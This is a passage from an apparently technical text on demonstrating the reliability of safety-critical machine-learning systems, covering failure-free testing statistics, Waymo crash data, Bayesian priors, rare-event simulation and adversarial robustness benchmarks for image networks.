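They add that testers of such expensive systems can rarely afford more than ten copies. Even the last row understates the time an actual demonstration would take. By the rule of three, 95 percent confidence would require $3 \times 10^{10}$ hours without a failure, or about 340 years with 10,000 copies.

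Many engineers hope to meet the failure target sooner by repairing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment on six programs. One program failed on 98 percent of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08 percent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but the 23rd fault would be so rare that finding it would take about 340,000 years. The other five programs would need between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

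Littlewood and Strigini observed the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later repairs remove faults that rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once every 5,000 years of running.

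They also give a rule of thumb for someone with no other evidence. After a time $t_0$ without failures, the probability of a further time $t$ without failures is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. To be 95 percent sure that it will run for another 1,000 hours, an assessor would need to have seen it run for 19,000 without failing. For an even chance of lasting another $10^9$ hours, the system must already have run successfully for $10^9$ hours. Better statistics cannot change this, because the problem is a lack of evidence.

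The yard is easier to test in one respect. A vehicle meets a person about once in 20 working hours, but testers can stage a meeting in five minutes, so an hour of testing covers as many meetings as 240 hours of work. Butler and Finelli found that compressing time in this way can make even extreme targets testable, for instance if a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second. Their flight-control example receives at least ten inputs a second, which leaves no idle time to remove. For the yard, compression is enough to test a channel, but testing the whole vehicle is feasible only if testers can also focus their sampling on the situations where it is most likely to fail.

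### Miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula to driverless cars, with each mile as a trial. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 0.0000000109)} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance, and they would have to do it without a single death. The result would show only that the cars are no more dangerous than average drivers. To show that they cause 20 percent fewer deaths, with 95 percent confidence and an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it exists, the same fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years. The corresponding test without failures takes far less driving for more common events, at 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes.

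When RAND published the study, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Its successor, Waymo, had covered over 220 million miles without a driver by March 2026, according to Quartz, and 271.3 million by the end of June. At that pace it would have passed RAND's 275 million within about a week. A distance that looked impossible for a test programme has proved possible for a taxi service, although the evidence came from public use after the cars were deployed.

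Waymo's figures through June compare its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Human benchmark | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | about 1,023 | about 182 | 82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury in a front-to-rear crash | 169 | 88 | 48% |

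*Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Waymo has for the first time expressed its record as a number of crashes avoided. The 841 in the title is the difference between 1,023 and 182 crashes in which someone was hurt, so it counts crashes rather than injuries.

These differences are far too large to be due to chance. Even with only about three serious crashes, a standard 95 percent interval for the reduction in such crashes is 85 to 99 percent, if the benchmark is right. The injury benchmark is adjusted for the 32 percent of human injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 percent.

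In an independent check on older data, IIHS researchers reviewed 736 crashes involving automated cars on public roads and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22 percent of them to the police. They could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because the other companies do not publish their mileage. A regulator therefore cannot compare crash rates across competing fleets.

Koopman (2025) warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that human crash rates vary greatly and that companies have an incentive to pick one that makes their vehicles look safer. In Waymo's own benchmarks, for example, the human rate for serious crashes is 0.39 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix. Waymo rightly adjusts for the areas where its cars drive, but it lacks the data to adjust for the time of day.

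Waymo includes deaths in its count of serious crashes but does not report them separately, because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. At RAND's national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over 271.3 million miles. A fleet with the same death rate would have no deaths over that distance about 5 percent of the time, and no more than one about 21 percent of the time. Only a record of no deaths would therefore come close to showing that the fleet is safer than human drivers. The national rate is also a poor comparison because it includes rural roads and freeways.

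Serious injuries have fallen by 95 percent. Deaths have probably fallen a lot too, but not necessarily in proportion, since the reduction in injury crashes varies from 48 percent for front-to-rear collisions to 97 percent for single-vehicle crashes. A fleet could also prevent most human mistakes but add a rare fault of its own. A software fault that killed someone once every 100 million miles on average would by itself nearly match the human death rate, yet it would have about a 7 percent chance of causing no deaths in 271.3 million miles.

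Waymo has also simulated how its software would have handled fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The simulated car avoided all of them when it took the place of the driver who started the crash, and 82 percent when it took the place of the other driver. This is useful evidence about the mistakes that people make, but not about mistakes that only a computer would make, because records of human crashes do not include them.

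### Using what engineers already know

A Bayesian calculation includes what engineers knew beforehand, which the tests so far ignore. The assessor starts with a *prior*, which gives a probability to each possible failure rate, and multiplies each probability by the chance that a system with that rate would have produced the test results. Rescaling these products so that they total 1 gives the *posterior*, the assessor's belief after the test. If the prior already gives most of the probability to low failure rates, a short test can be enough.

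Nobody has a belief about every possible failure rate, so assessors tend to choose a convenient curve as their prior. When a test produces few or no failures, the shape of that curve can largely determine the answer. *Conservative Bayesian inference* avoids this problem by requiring only the beliefs an assessor can defend, and then using the least favourable prior that fits them.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, work this out for an assessor who has confidence $\theta$ that the system meets an engineering goal $\varepsilon$, and who wants to show that it meets a looser limit $p$. The least favourable case is that a good system only just meets the goal and a bad one only just exceeds the limit, since these are the hardest to tell apart. After $n$ demands without a failure, the assessor's confidence that the system is within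 the limit is at least

$$c = \frac{\theta\,(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta\,(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)\,(1-p)^n}$$

For the yard's scanner, let the goal be 1 failure in 10,000 demands and the limit 1 in 1,000. The number of demands needed for 95 percent confidence depends heavily on the prior:

| Confidence in the goal before the test | Demands without a failure |
|---:|---:|
| 10% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
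| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

The ordinary test needs 2,995. A prior confidence of 90 percent saves nearly three quarters of the work, but one of 50 percent saves nothing. The last row is a warning, because an assessor who starts out 95 percent sure needs no test at all. (Here the 95 percent is the assessor's belief about the scanner, not a confidence level.)

Zhao and colleagues find the same pattern for driverless cars. RAND's estimate of the test driving required was 275 million miles without a death. That figure would fall to 69 million with 90 percent prior confidence that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers, but rise to 476 million with only 10 percent prior confidence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also concludes that a strong prior could make road testing feasible.

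So the method depends on whether anyone can justify 90 percent. Littlewood and Strigini offer a way to judge this. If a development method has succeeded on all of $n$ earlier products, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds again is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

To reach 90 percent, the scanner's maker would need eight similar scanners that all met the goal of 1 in 10,000. Showing that each one met it would take about 30,000 demands without a failure. A maker with years of records from working scanners might have this evidence, and engineers can verify the scanner's simple conventional software directly. The method helps least with the network, which has no comparable history. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing strong prior confidence on simple safety subsystems that avoid machine learning.

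A failure also lengthens the test more when the prior is strong. Assume that the assessor is 90 percent sure the scanner meets the goal and accepts that no scanner could do better than 1 failure in a million demands. If the scanner fails once, the test grows from 830 demands to about 7,660, well above the 4,742 that the ordinary method requires. A very good scanner would almost never fail in such a short test, so a single failure is strong evidence that the assessor was too optimistic.

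Salako and Muhammad show that a seemingly harmless prior can greatly reduce the number of test demands needed to support a claim. The 4,602 demands in Littlewood and Wright's rule come from a prior that treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Salako and Muhammad kept only the probabilities this prior gives to three ranges: below 1 in a million, between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. Under the least favourable prior that matches those three probabilities, the same claim requires 46,861 demands. The tenfold difference therefore comes entirely from the prior's shape within the ranges, which nobody had justified.

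Prior knowledge doesn't make the target for the whole vehicle practical to test either. Even starting with 90 percent confidence in a goal of 1 failure in 10 million demands, the owner would need about 830,000 demands, or 83 years of the fleet's work, to support a limit of 1 in a million.

### What spoils a test

All these calculations assume that the software is unchanged, the conditions are realistic, every failure is detected, and demands are independent. Each assumption is easy to violate without anyone noticing.

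A test that leaves out difficult conditions can pass a network that exceeds the failure limit in use. An improved network might miss 1 person in 10,000 by day and 1 in 100 at night. It would have a 74 percent chance of passing a test of 2,995 daytime meetings. If half its meetings in use were at night, it would miss about 1 person in 200, five times the limit. Littlewood and Strigini add that nobody knows how to convert a failure rate from one environment to another.

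Zhao and colleagues calculate how much doubt about a new environment increases the test driving needed there. In their example, cars that have driven 69 million miles in one city without a death move to a second city. If the assessor is 99 percent sure that the second city is no more dangerous for the cars, they need to drive about 19 million more miles there. If the assessor is only 80 percent sure, they need to drive about 170 million, far more than the first city required.

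Dependence between tests is harder to spot. If testers stage 3,000 meetings on 30 evenings, with 100 meetings on each, the meetings on one evening share the same weather, the same dummy and the same dirt on the lens. In the worst case, all 100 have the same result, and the testers have only 30 independent demands, which support a bound of nearly 1 in 10. Milder dependence also does damage. Survey statisticians use the approximation

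$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the size of each batch and $\rho$ is the correlation within it. A correlation of just 0.05 reduces the 3,000 meetings to the equivalent of about 500, and the bound loosens from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 170. It is far better to stage ten meetings on each of 300 evenings. Video makes the problem worse, because a million frames may show only a few hundred different people.

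*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to cases where an assessor doubts that successive miles are independent. In these cases, consecutive failures require more additional testing than the same number of scattered failures. Salako and Muhammad note that even small departures from independence can significantly change the conclusions.

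Wrong labels can hide real failures or make correct outputs look like failures. If the people who label test recordings overlook half of the workers whom the network also overlooks, the test detects only half of the failures, and 3,000 clean demands support a bound of 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 1,000. If 0.5 percent of the labels are wrong, 3,000 recordings will have about 15 labelling errors, while a network right at the limit would fail on only about three. Testers therefore need to check every apparent failure by hand, along with a random sample of the apparent successes.

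Developers can also wear out a good test set by using it repeatedly. If they try 20 networks that all sit right at the limit, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

Reporting only the network that passes out of 20 attempts would raise the risk of false assurance from 5 percent to 64 percent. The real figure would be lower because results on a shared test set are not fully independent. But developers raise the risk again if they study their failures on that set and adjust the next network to suit it. The best protection is for a separate team to keep the test set secret and use it once. If the team must allow 20 attempts, it can divide the 5 percent risk among the attempts, which roughly doubles the length of each test to about 6,000 demands.

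A test result applies only to the software version tested. Koopman warns that every update to a driverless car, perhaps weekly, could invalidate its earlier record. Waymo's total of 271.3 million miles combines many software releases, because splitting the miles by release would leave too few for each comparison. The total is good evidence about what the company's cars have done so far, but weaker evidence about the current version, which has driven only a small part of that distance.

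## Estimating failures too rare to meet in testing

Testing the whole yard vehicle would take about three million staged meetings, or 28 years. If one computer needs a minute to simulate a meeting, including the camera images and laser echoes, a hundred computers can simulate three million meetings in three weeks. But a run of that length with no failures would only show that the failure probability is below the target. To estimate a probability near one in a million to within about 14 percent, testers need to see about 50 failures. That takes about 50 million simulated meetings, or about a year on the same computers. Retraining the network means making a new estimate.

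Testers can get an estimate much sooner if they make most of the simulated encounters dangerous and then correct the estimate for the excess of dangerous cases.

### Importance sampling

In *importance sampling*, testers draw situations from a distribution $q$ that makes dangerous ones common, instead of from the operational profile $p$. They then multiply each failure by the ratio of the two probabilities:

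$$P(\text{failure}) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

$F(x_i)$ is 1 if the vehicle fails in situation $x_i$ and 0 if it does not. Suppose a worker is crouching beside a wheel at dusk in 1 meeting in 1,000, and testers simulate this situation in half of 10,000 runs. Each failure there has a weight of $0.001/0.5 = 0.002$. If the vehicle fails in 50 of these 5,000 runs and in none of the others, the estimate is

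$$\frac{50 \times 0.002}{10{,}000} = 0.00001$$

With 10,000 runs drawn from the operational profile, the testers would have had about a 90 percent chance of seeing no failure at all.

The weakness is in the other 5,000 runs, which each have a weight of about 2, so a single failure among them would have made the estimate 21 times as large. By themselves, 5,000 runs without a failure only show that the failure rate in all other situations is below about 6 in 10,000, which is 60 times the estimate. The estimate of 1 in 100,000 is therefore right only if the testers were right about where the failures are.

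The formula is correct on average as long as $q$ gives some probability to every situation in which the vehicle can fail. A tiny probability is enough, but a situation that unlikely may never appear in a run. Arief, Cen and colleagues (2022) warn in *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* that rarity can cause dangerous underestimates that are extremely hard to detect. The usual error margin doesn't reliably reveal them, because testers calculate it from the failures they have seen. Arief and colleagues used a neural network to find a good sampling distribution, and needed 43 times fewer samples than plain sampling to reach a relative error of 10 percent.

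Testers can guard against missed failure regions by drawing a tenth of all runs from the operational profile, which ensures that no weight exceeds 10. They can also run a separate search for any way to make the vehicle fail. If it finds a failure where $q$ is close to zero, they need a new $q$. A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence, since such searches usually cover only a limited part of the failure space, according to *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026).

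### Multilevel splitting

*Multilevel splitting* requires less knowledge of where the failures are. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) describes a common version, subset simulation, as replacing one rare event with a series of nested events that are each more frequent. In the yard it could work like this:

1. Define a danger score, such as the smallest gap between the vehicle and the person. A gap of zero is a failure.
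2. Simulate 1,000 meetings drawn from the operational profile.
3. Keep the worst half, meaning the 500 runs with the smallest gaps. The largest gap among them becomes the first level.
4. Copy the surviving runs to bring the number back to 1,000, and slightly change the person's position, the light or the speed in the copies. Reject any change that takes a run back above the level, and favour changes that are likely under the operational profile.
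5. Repeat from step 3 until half of the runs end in a collision.

Each level halves the probability. If the procedure takes twenty levels, the estimate is

$$0.5^{20} \approx 0.00000095$$

or about 9.5 in ten million. With $N$ samples at each of $L$ levels, the ideal relative error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{L\,(1-0.5)}{0.5\,N}} = \sqrt{\frac{20}{1{,}000}} \approx 14\%$$

This takes 20,000 simulated meetings, or two weeks on one computer. Plain sampling would need about 52 million meetings for the same precision, or 100 years on that computer.

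The actual error is larger than the formula predicts, because the formula assumes that the 1,000 samples at each level are independent, whereas copies resemble the runs they came from. Even if chance alone decided which runs survived, only about 80 of the original 1,000 would have descendants among the final failures. If this resemblance makes 1,000 samples only as informative as 250 independent ones, the relative error doubles to 28 percent. Efficiency also depends strongly on the choice of levels, as *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) notes.

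A poor danger score does more harm than either. Suppose the yard vehicle can hit people in two ways. On wet ground it brakes late, so the gap shrinks gradually as conditions worsen. With a crouching worker, it stops five metres away unless both sensors miss the person, in which case it does not stop at all. Most runs with crouching workers look safe, so the procedure tends to discard them at the early levels, and the final estimate may include only collisions on wet ground.

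According to *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025), a higher score should mean a higher probability of failure from that point on. The paper describes earlier ways of deriving scores as ineffective when failure depends on unlikely timing. For example, a person might step out during the half-second when the laser scanner restarts. A score based on the gap doesn't reflect when the next restart is due.

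Testers can repeat the whole procedure from different random starts. Widely scattered results are a warning, but close agreement gives only limited reassurance, because every repetition may miss the same region. A better check is to use a different score, such as the network's lowest confidence during the approach. Testers can also make the simulated yard so difficult that the vehicle fails once in 1,000 meetings, then compare the estimates from splitting and plain sampling.

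*From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how industry tests automated driving, reports that practitioners already use similar techniques but see scenarios with many variables as a key limitation.

### Random changes to one input

The same methods can measure how a network responds to small random changes in an image. *Probabilistic robustness* is the share of such changes that leave the output the same. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, defines it for an input $x$ as

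$$PR(x, \gamma) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\mathbf{1}\{N(x') = N(x)\}\big]$$

Here $N$ is the network, and $x'$ is a randomly altered version of $x$, drawn from a stated distribution and within a distance $\gamma$ of $x$. For the photograph with random dust described earlier, the estimated robustness is 0.999. Zhao considers this measure more practical than worst-case robustness when there is no attacker, because a small enough risk is acceptable even if it is not zero.

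Averaging over the operational profile gives a figure for the whole network. If the average robustness is 0.9999 for daytime images and 0.99 for night images, and a tenth of images come from the night, then

$$0.9 \times 0.9999 + 0.1 \times 0.99 = 0.99891$$

Random changes would alter the network's answer about 0.11 percent of the time. The definition compares that answer with the network's own answer before the change, so this is not yet an error rate. A network that always reported an empty lane would have perfect robustness. To obtain a reliability figure, engineers must replace $N(x)$ in the definition with the correct answer.

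Zhao surveyed 15 papers on estimating such quantities. Most of their methods belong to four families:

| Method | What it needs | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sampling | The network's outputs | Counts changed answers and adds a statistical margin | Needs many samples if changes are rare |
| Multilevel splitting | The network's outputs | Moves in stages towards inputs that change the answer | Can miss separate failure regions |
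| Gradient-guided sampling | The network's weights | Calculates which alterations bring a changed answer closer | Is unavailable to an outside tester without the weights |
| Analytical bounds | The network's weights | Follows the uncertainty through the layers and bounds the result | Can give bounds too loose to be useful |

The number of samples needed also depends on the statistical bound used. Several papers use Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an observed share can be from the true one. In its basic form, it takes about 1.5 million samples to show with 95 percent confidence that the true share is at most 0.1 percentage points above the observed one. If no sample changes the answer, the exact calculation for failure-free testing needs only 2,995 samples to show with the same confidence that the true share is at most 0.1 percent.

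Zhao found no benchmark that compares the methods, so nobody can rank them fairly. Twelve of the 15 papers study random noise on pixel values, and only two study changes such as rotation. This is weak evidence for a yard where rain, glare and dirt are the likely disturbances.

### From robustness to a failure rate

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, combine robustness with the operational profile. Their reliability assessment model divides all possible inputs into small cells and adds up the results:

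$$\lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{m} Op_i\,\lambda_i$$

This is the earlier sum for the expected error $G$ (here called $\lambda$), with cells in place of situations. $Op_i$ is the probability that the next input falls in cell $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the network's error rate there. Each cell must be small enough that all its inputs have the same correct label. Dong and colleagues choose the cell size by measuring how close together examples with different labels are.

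The model was first tried on points in a square, which was divided into 62,500 cells. The estimated error rate was 0.49 percent, but the network got 1.8 percent of an ordinary test set wrong. For a second set, with sparse data, the figures were 0.83 and 8.0 percent, and for a third, with dense data, 0.52 and 0.79 percent. If the test points come from the operational profile, the two figures in each pair should be about the same.

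The low estimate for the first set, which Dong and colleagues take as a sign that the network is robust, more likely results from how the model handles cells that contain no labelled example. In those cells, the model uses the network's majority answer as the correct one, so a network that is wrong throughout a cell counts as right. This would also explain why the gap is widest where the data are sparse.

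Images have far too many possible cells to test them all. Dong and colleagues therefore compress each image into 8 or 16 numbers, estimate the operational profile in that smaller space, and test a random sample of cells with multilevel splitting. They compared ordinary networks with networks that had undergone *adversarial training*, which means training on adversarial examples:

| Images | Training | Ordinary test error | Estimated failure rate |
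|---|---|---:|---:|
| Handwritten digits | Ordinary | 2.4% | 0.05% |
| Handwritten digits | Adversarial | 2.1% | 0.02% |
| Small colour photographs | Ordinary | 8.5% | 31.5% |
| Small colour photographs | Adversarial | 16.3% | 9.7% |

The ordinary network has a lower test error on photographs, but its estimated failure rate is three times as high. The estimate assumes random noise of up to a tenth of the brightness range on every pixel value, and a working camera may never produce that much. Anyone who relies on the estimate needs evidence that the assumed noise is realistic.

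Some results for single cells are also hard to interpret. For two adversarially trained networks, the estimated error shares around one image were $1.93 \times 10^{-22}$ and $1.92 \times 10^{-22}$. Both are almost exactly $e^{-50}$, which suggests that the program stopped at a preset limit. If so, they show only that the error shares were too small to measure.

Dong and colleagues also applied the model to two vehicles. One, a simulated underwater robot, inspected a wave tank and had to recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and its docking cage. Its detector was trained on images from a different, larger simulated pool. Adversarial training lowered the estimated failure rate, but *average precision* (a score between 0 and 1 that reflects both missed objects and false detections) fell from 0.92 to 0.85.

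The other vehicle was a real wheeled robot that recognised five traffic signs. Adversarial training lowered the network's average precision from 0.99 to 0.80, and from 0.99 to 0.52 for the one-way sign. Dong and colleagues concluded that such a large loss can make a network less reliable overall. They compared their estimates with other measures of robustness but did not check them against failures counted on later missions. The case studies therefore show that engineers can do the calculation, but not that its result is accurate.

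The model depends on seven assumptions, each of which could fail in the yard:

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The data show how close differently labelled inputs can be. | A new image of a half-hidden worker looks almost the same as one of an empty lane. |
| The data match the operational profile. | Engineers collected equal numbers of day and night images. |
| All inputs in a cell have the same correct label. | One cell contains both a faint figure and a shadow. |
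| The network beats random guessing in every cell. | It nearly always misses people in dark coats. |
| All inputs in a cell are equally likely. | Rain makes streaks, not even noise. |
| The estimates for different cells are independent. | One mistake in the operational profile affects thousands of cells. |
| Most of the uncertainty comes from testing only some cells. | The operational profile is a bigger source of error. |

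Dong and colleagues discuss these weaknesses and admit that the independence assumption is hard to justify, but they doubt that any equally rigorous model makes weaker assumptions.

### Accelerated driving tests

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate crash rates. They fitted simulated traffic to large records of ordinary driving, and trained a neural network to decide when a nearby car should make a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in. The rest of the traffic behaved normally. They weighted each test by dividing each manoeuvre's natural probability by its probability in the test, then multiplying these ratios over all time steps. Most moments in traffic do not affect whether a crash happens, so they trained the network only on the critical ones, which made up less than 1 percent of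 the time steps.

On a simulated two-lane highway, the results were as follows:

| | Ordinary simulated traffic | Accelerated traffic |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tests needed for a margin of ±30% | 190 million | 91,000 |
| Crashes per million tests, before weighting | 0.158 | 3,210 |

After weighting, the two crash rates agreed within the precision of the experiment. The 234 million ordinary tests contained only about 37 crashes, so a bias of up to about a quarter could have gone unnoticed.

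Another version of the training produced more and more simulated crashes as it went on, but its weighted estimate was too low. It used only situations that it had generated, so it could not find a type of crash that was missing from them. A rising number of simulated crashes therefore does not prove that the estimate is good.

Feng and colleagues also drove a real car among virtual traffic on two test tracks in Michigan. They needed 156 tests on one and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million in ordinary traffic. They used a simplified traffic model for these tests. The car received the positions of the virtual vehicles by radio, so the result covers how the car plans and steers, but not whether its sensors detect other vehicles. A similar test in the yard would not test the network that detects people.

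*TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to construction zones, weather, pedestrians and cyclists. It gives each dangerous event a trigger, a behaviour and a probability. A rear-end collision, for instance, might become possible when a driver is within 20 metres of a car moving at least 5 metres a second more slowly. It adjusts the probabilities so that the simulator's overall accident rate matches real statistics. This makes the level of danger more realistic, but it also means that the match is not independent evidence that the simulator is right.

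Other recent work focuses on finding failures. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tested a commercial self-driving truck system and found rare failures where plain sampling found none. It then looked for patterns of sensor noise common to the failures, which can help engineers locate the fault. Zhou (2025), in *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, rebuilt situations from Chinese crash records and tested Baidu's Apollo driving software in them. The search covered 96.83 percent of the crash scenarios.

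Finding failures helps with repairs, but counting them does not give a failure rate unless each is weighted correctly. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises researchers who report failure rates without showing that the rates reflect real outcomes. In one set of 52 scenarios it examined, only 4 were distinct, and the rest differed only in objects irrelevant to the car's decisions.

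### Checking the simulator

Even a perfect sampling method estimates only how often the vehicle fails in the simulator. Yan, Zou and colleagues point out in *Learning Naturalistic Driving Environment with Statistical Realism* that if the distances between simulated cars differ from those on real roads, the simulator can understate the crash rate and make a driverless car look safer than it is.

They compared their own simulator with traffic at a busy roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan, where roadside sensors record every vehicle's path. The comparison covered speeds, distances, how drivers give way, near misses, and the rate, type and severity of crashes. Crashes are rare even at this roundabout, which has the fourth-highest crash rate in the state, so they ran about 15,000 simulated hours. They also checked simulated crashes against videos and police reports.

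A neural network trained on the recorded paths reproduced normal driving well, but its simulated vehicles crashed unrealistically often. Yan and colleagues therefore added a program that corrects most dangerous moves and lets some through. The simulated crash rate depends heavily on how many it lets through, and the right number may differ between roundabouts. The recordings also show how people drive among other people, who may behave differently around driverless vehicles. Workers in a yard, for example, might step in front of one more readily because they trust it to stop.

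Small errors in a simulator multiply under splitting. If 55 percent of real meetings would pass each level, instead of the simulated 50 percent, the true failure probability would be

$$0.55^{20} \approx 0.0000064$$

This is nearly seven times the estimate. Testers can check the early levels by measuring the gap in staged meetings with a dummy. If the simulator is right, about 94 of 3,000 such meetings should pass the fifth level, but only about 3 should pass the tenth. The last ten levels lower the estimate by another factor of about 1,000, and testers have to trust the simulator for those.

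## Bounding the effect of manipulation

Simulation can show how often random dust changes the yard network's answer, but an attacker searches for a change that works. Engineers can bound the network's vulnerability to such attacks from both sides. A successful attack gives a lower bound, and a *certificate*, a mathematical proof that no alteration within a stated set can change the output, gives an upper bound.

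Both need a limit on the size of the alteration, since an attacker without one could replace the whole image. Researchers mostly use one of two limits. The $\ell_\infty$ limit caps the change to each value in the image, commonly at 8 of the 255 steps of brightness (8/255). The $\ell_2$ limit caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker can make many tiny changes or a few large ones.

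### Testing by attack

An engineer who has the weights can calculate whether raising or lowering each value in an image would increase the loss. The most common attack, *projected gradient descent*, repeats this step:

$$\delta \leftarrow \text{clip}\big(\delta + \alpha \times \text{sign}(\nabla_\delta L(f(x+\delta), y))\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its label, $f$ the network, $L$ the loss and $\delta$ the alteration so far. The gradient $\nabla_\delta$ gives the slope of the loss with respect to each value in $\delta$, and the sign keeps only the direction of each slope. Each value moves by $\alpha$, such as 2/255, and clipping returns any value that has passed the limit to the limit.

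If the attack fails, either the network is robust or the attack is poor. Testers can make the second explanation less likely:

- They use several attacks with many random starts, and count an image as broken if any attempt succeeds. If three attacks each fool the network on 10 of 100 images, and never on the same ones, the network is vulnerable on 30.
- They adapt the attack to the defence, with full knowledge of how it works.
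- They remove the limit on the alteration. The attack should then always succeed, and if it doesn't, the attack program has a fault.

The strongest result is the one to report, and it is still only a lower bound on the vulnerability.

The RobustBench comparison runs a fixed set of white-box and black-box attacks known as AutoAttack. *Robust accuracy* is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly after all of them. The main RobustBench leaderboard uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, with a limit of 8/255 per value:

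| Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Early adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| A leading network from 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| Top of the leaderboard | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained the network at the top of RobustBench's ten-class ranking in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Its robust accuracy is still roughly in line with the National Academies' figure of not much above 70 percent. With 100 classes, the best robust accuracy in the benchmark is only 42.66 percent.

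### Defences that later attacks broke

Many defences have worked only against the attacks their inventors tried. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine recent defences and found that seven relied on hiding the model's gradients from the attacker. They broke six of those seven completely and one partly. Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues bypassed thirteen more, even though the inventors had tried to adapt their own test attacks to the defences.

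A defence can easily hide the slopes without making the network much harder to fool. Suppose it rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before the network receives it. A tiny change usually disappears in the rounding, so every slope is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. But the attacker can calculate the slopes as if there were no rounding, then use the resulting alteration on the real system.

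Four published defences on the leaderboard have robust accuracies between 0 and 1.4 percent. Another had 18.5 percent robust accuracy under AutoAttack but only 7.4 percent under a stronger attack.

A more recent case is *MeanSparse* (2024), which adds a step to an already robust network. The step replaces values inside the network that lie close to their average with the average itself, which flattens some of the slopes. It seemed to help until testers adapted the attack to it:

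| Images | Robust accuracy without the step | With it, standard attack | With it, adapted attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10, first network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, second network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| 100 classes | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

All three networks ended up slightly worse than before. The inventors had tried their own adapted attack on a smaller network and still measured a gain of 2.0 to 3.7 points. That doesn't contradict the table, because the networks differ, but it is a good reason to have someone else design the attack. Old figures also remain in use after they have been corrected. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still gives 75.28 percent as the best robust accuracy, two points above the corrected result for that network.

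Even a strong attack test covers only the kinds of alteration it includes. *Auto-ART* (2026) tests ten networks from the leaderboard with three measures of an alteration's size, and argues that this exposes worst-case failures that testing with a single measure would miss. None of the three measures describes a sticker or a projected pattern.

### Adversarial training and its price

The best networks on the leaderboard owe their robustness to adversarial training. Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that give a low average loss on the images as they are. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low average loss after an attacker has done the worst to each image:

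$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta}\ L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

For every batch of images, the training program runs a short attack, typically ten steps, against the current weights. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that this takes nine times as much computation per batch as ordinary training. They also trained on 300 million artificial images, because robustness takes far more data than ordinary accuracy.

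Robust training usually makes a network less accurate on unaltered images. Bunzel compared 186 robust networks with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 limit, robust networks scored on average 12.0 percentage points below the best ordinary network and 7.6 below ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The second figure is the better estimate of the training's effect. Many of the comparisons behind it are between similar designs, but those between identical designs alone give 7.9 points. For larger photographs, with a limit of 4/255, the loss was 8.5 points.

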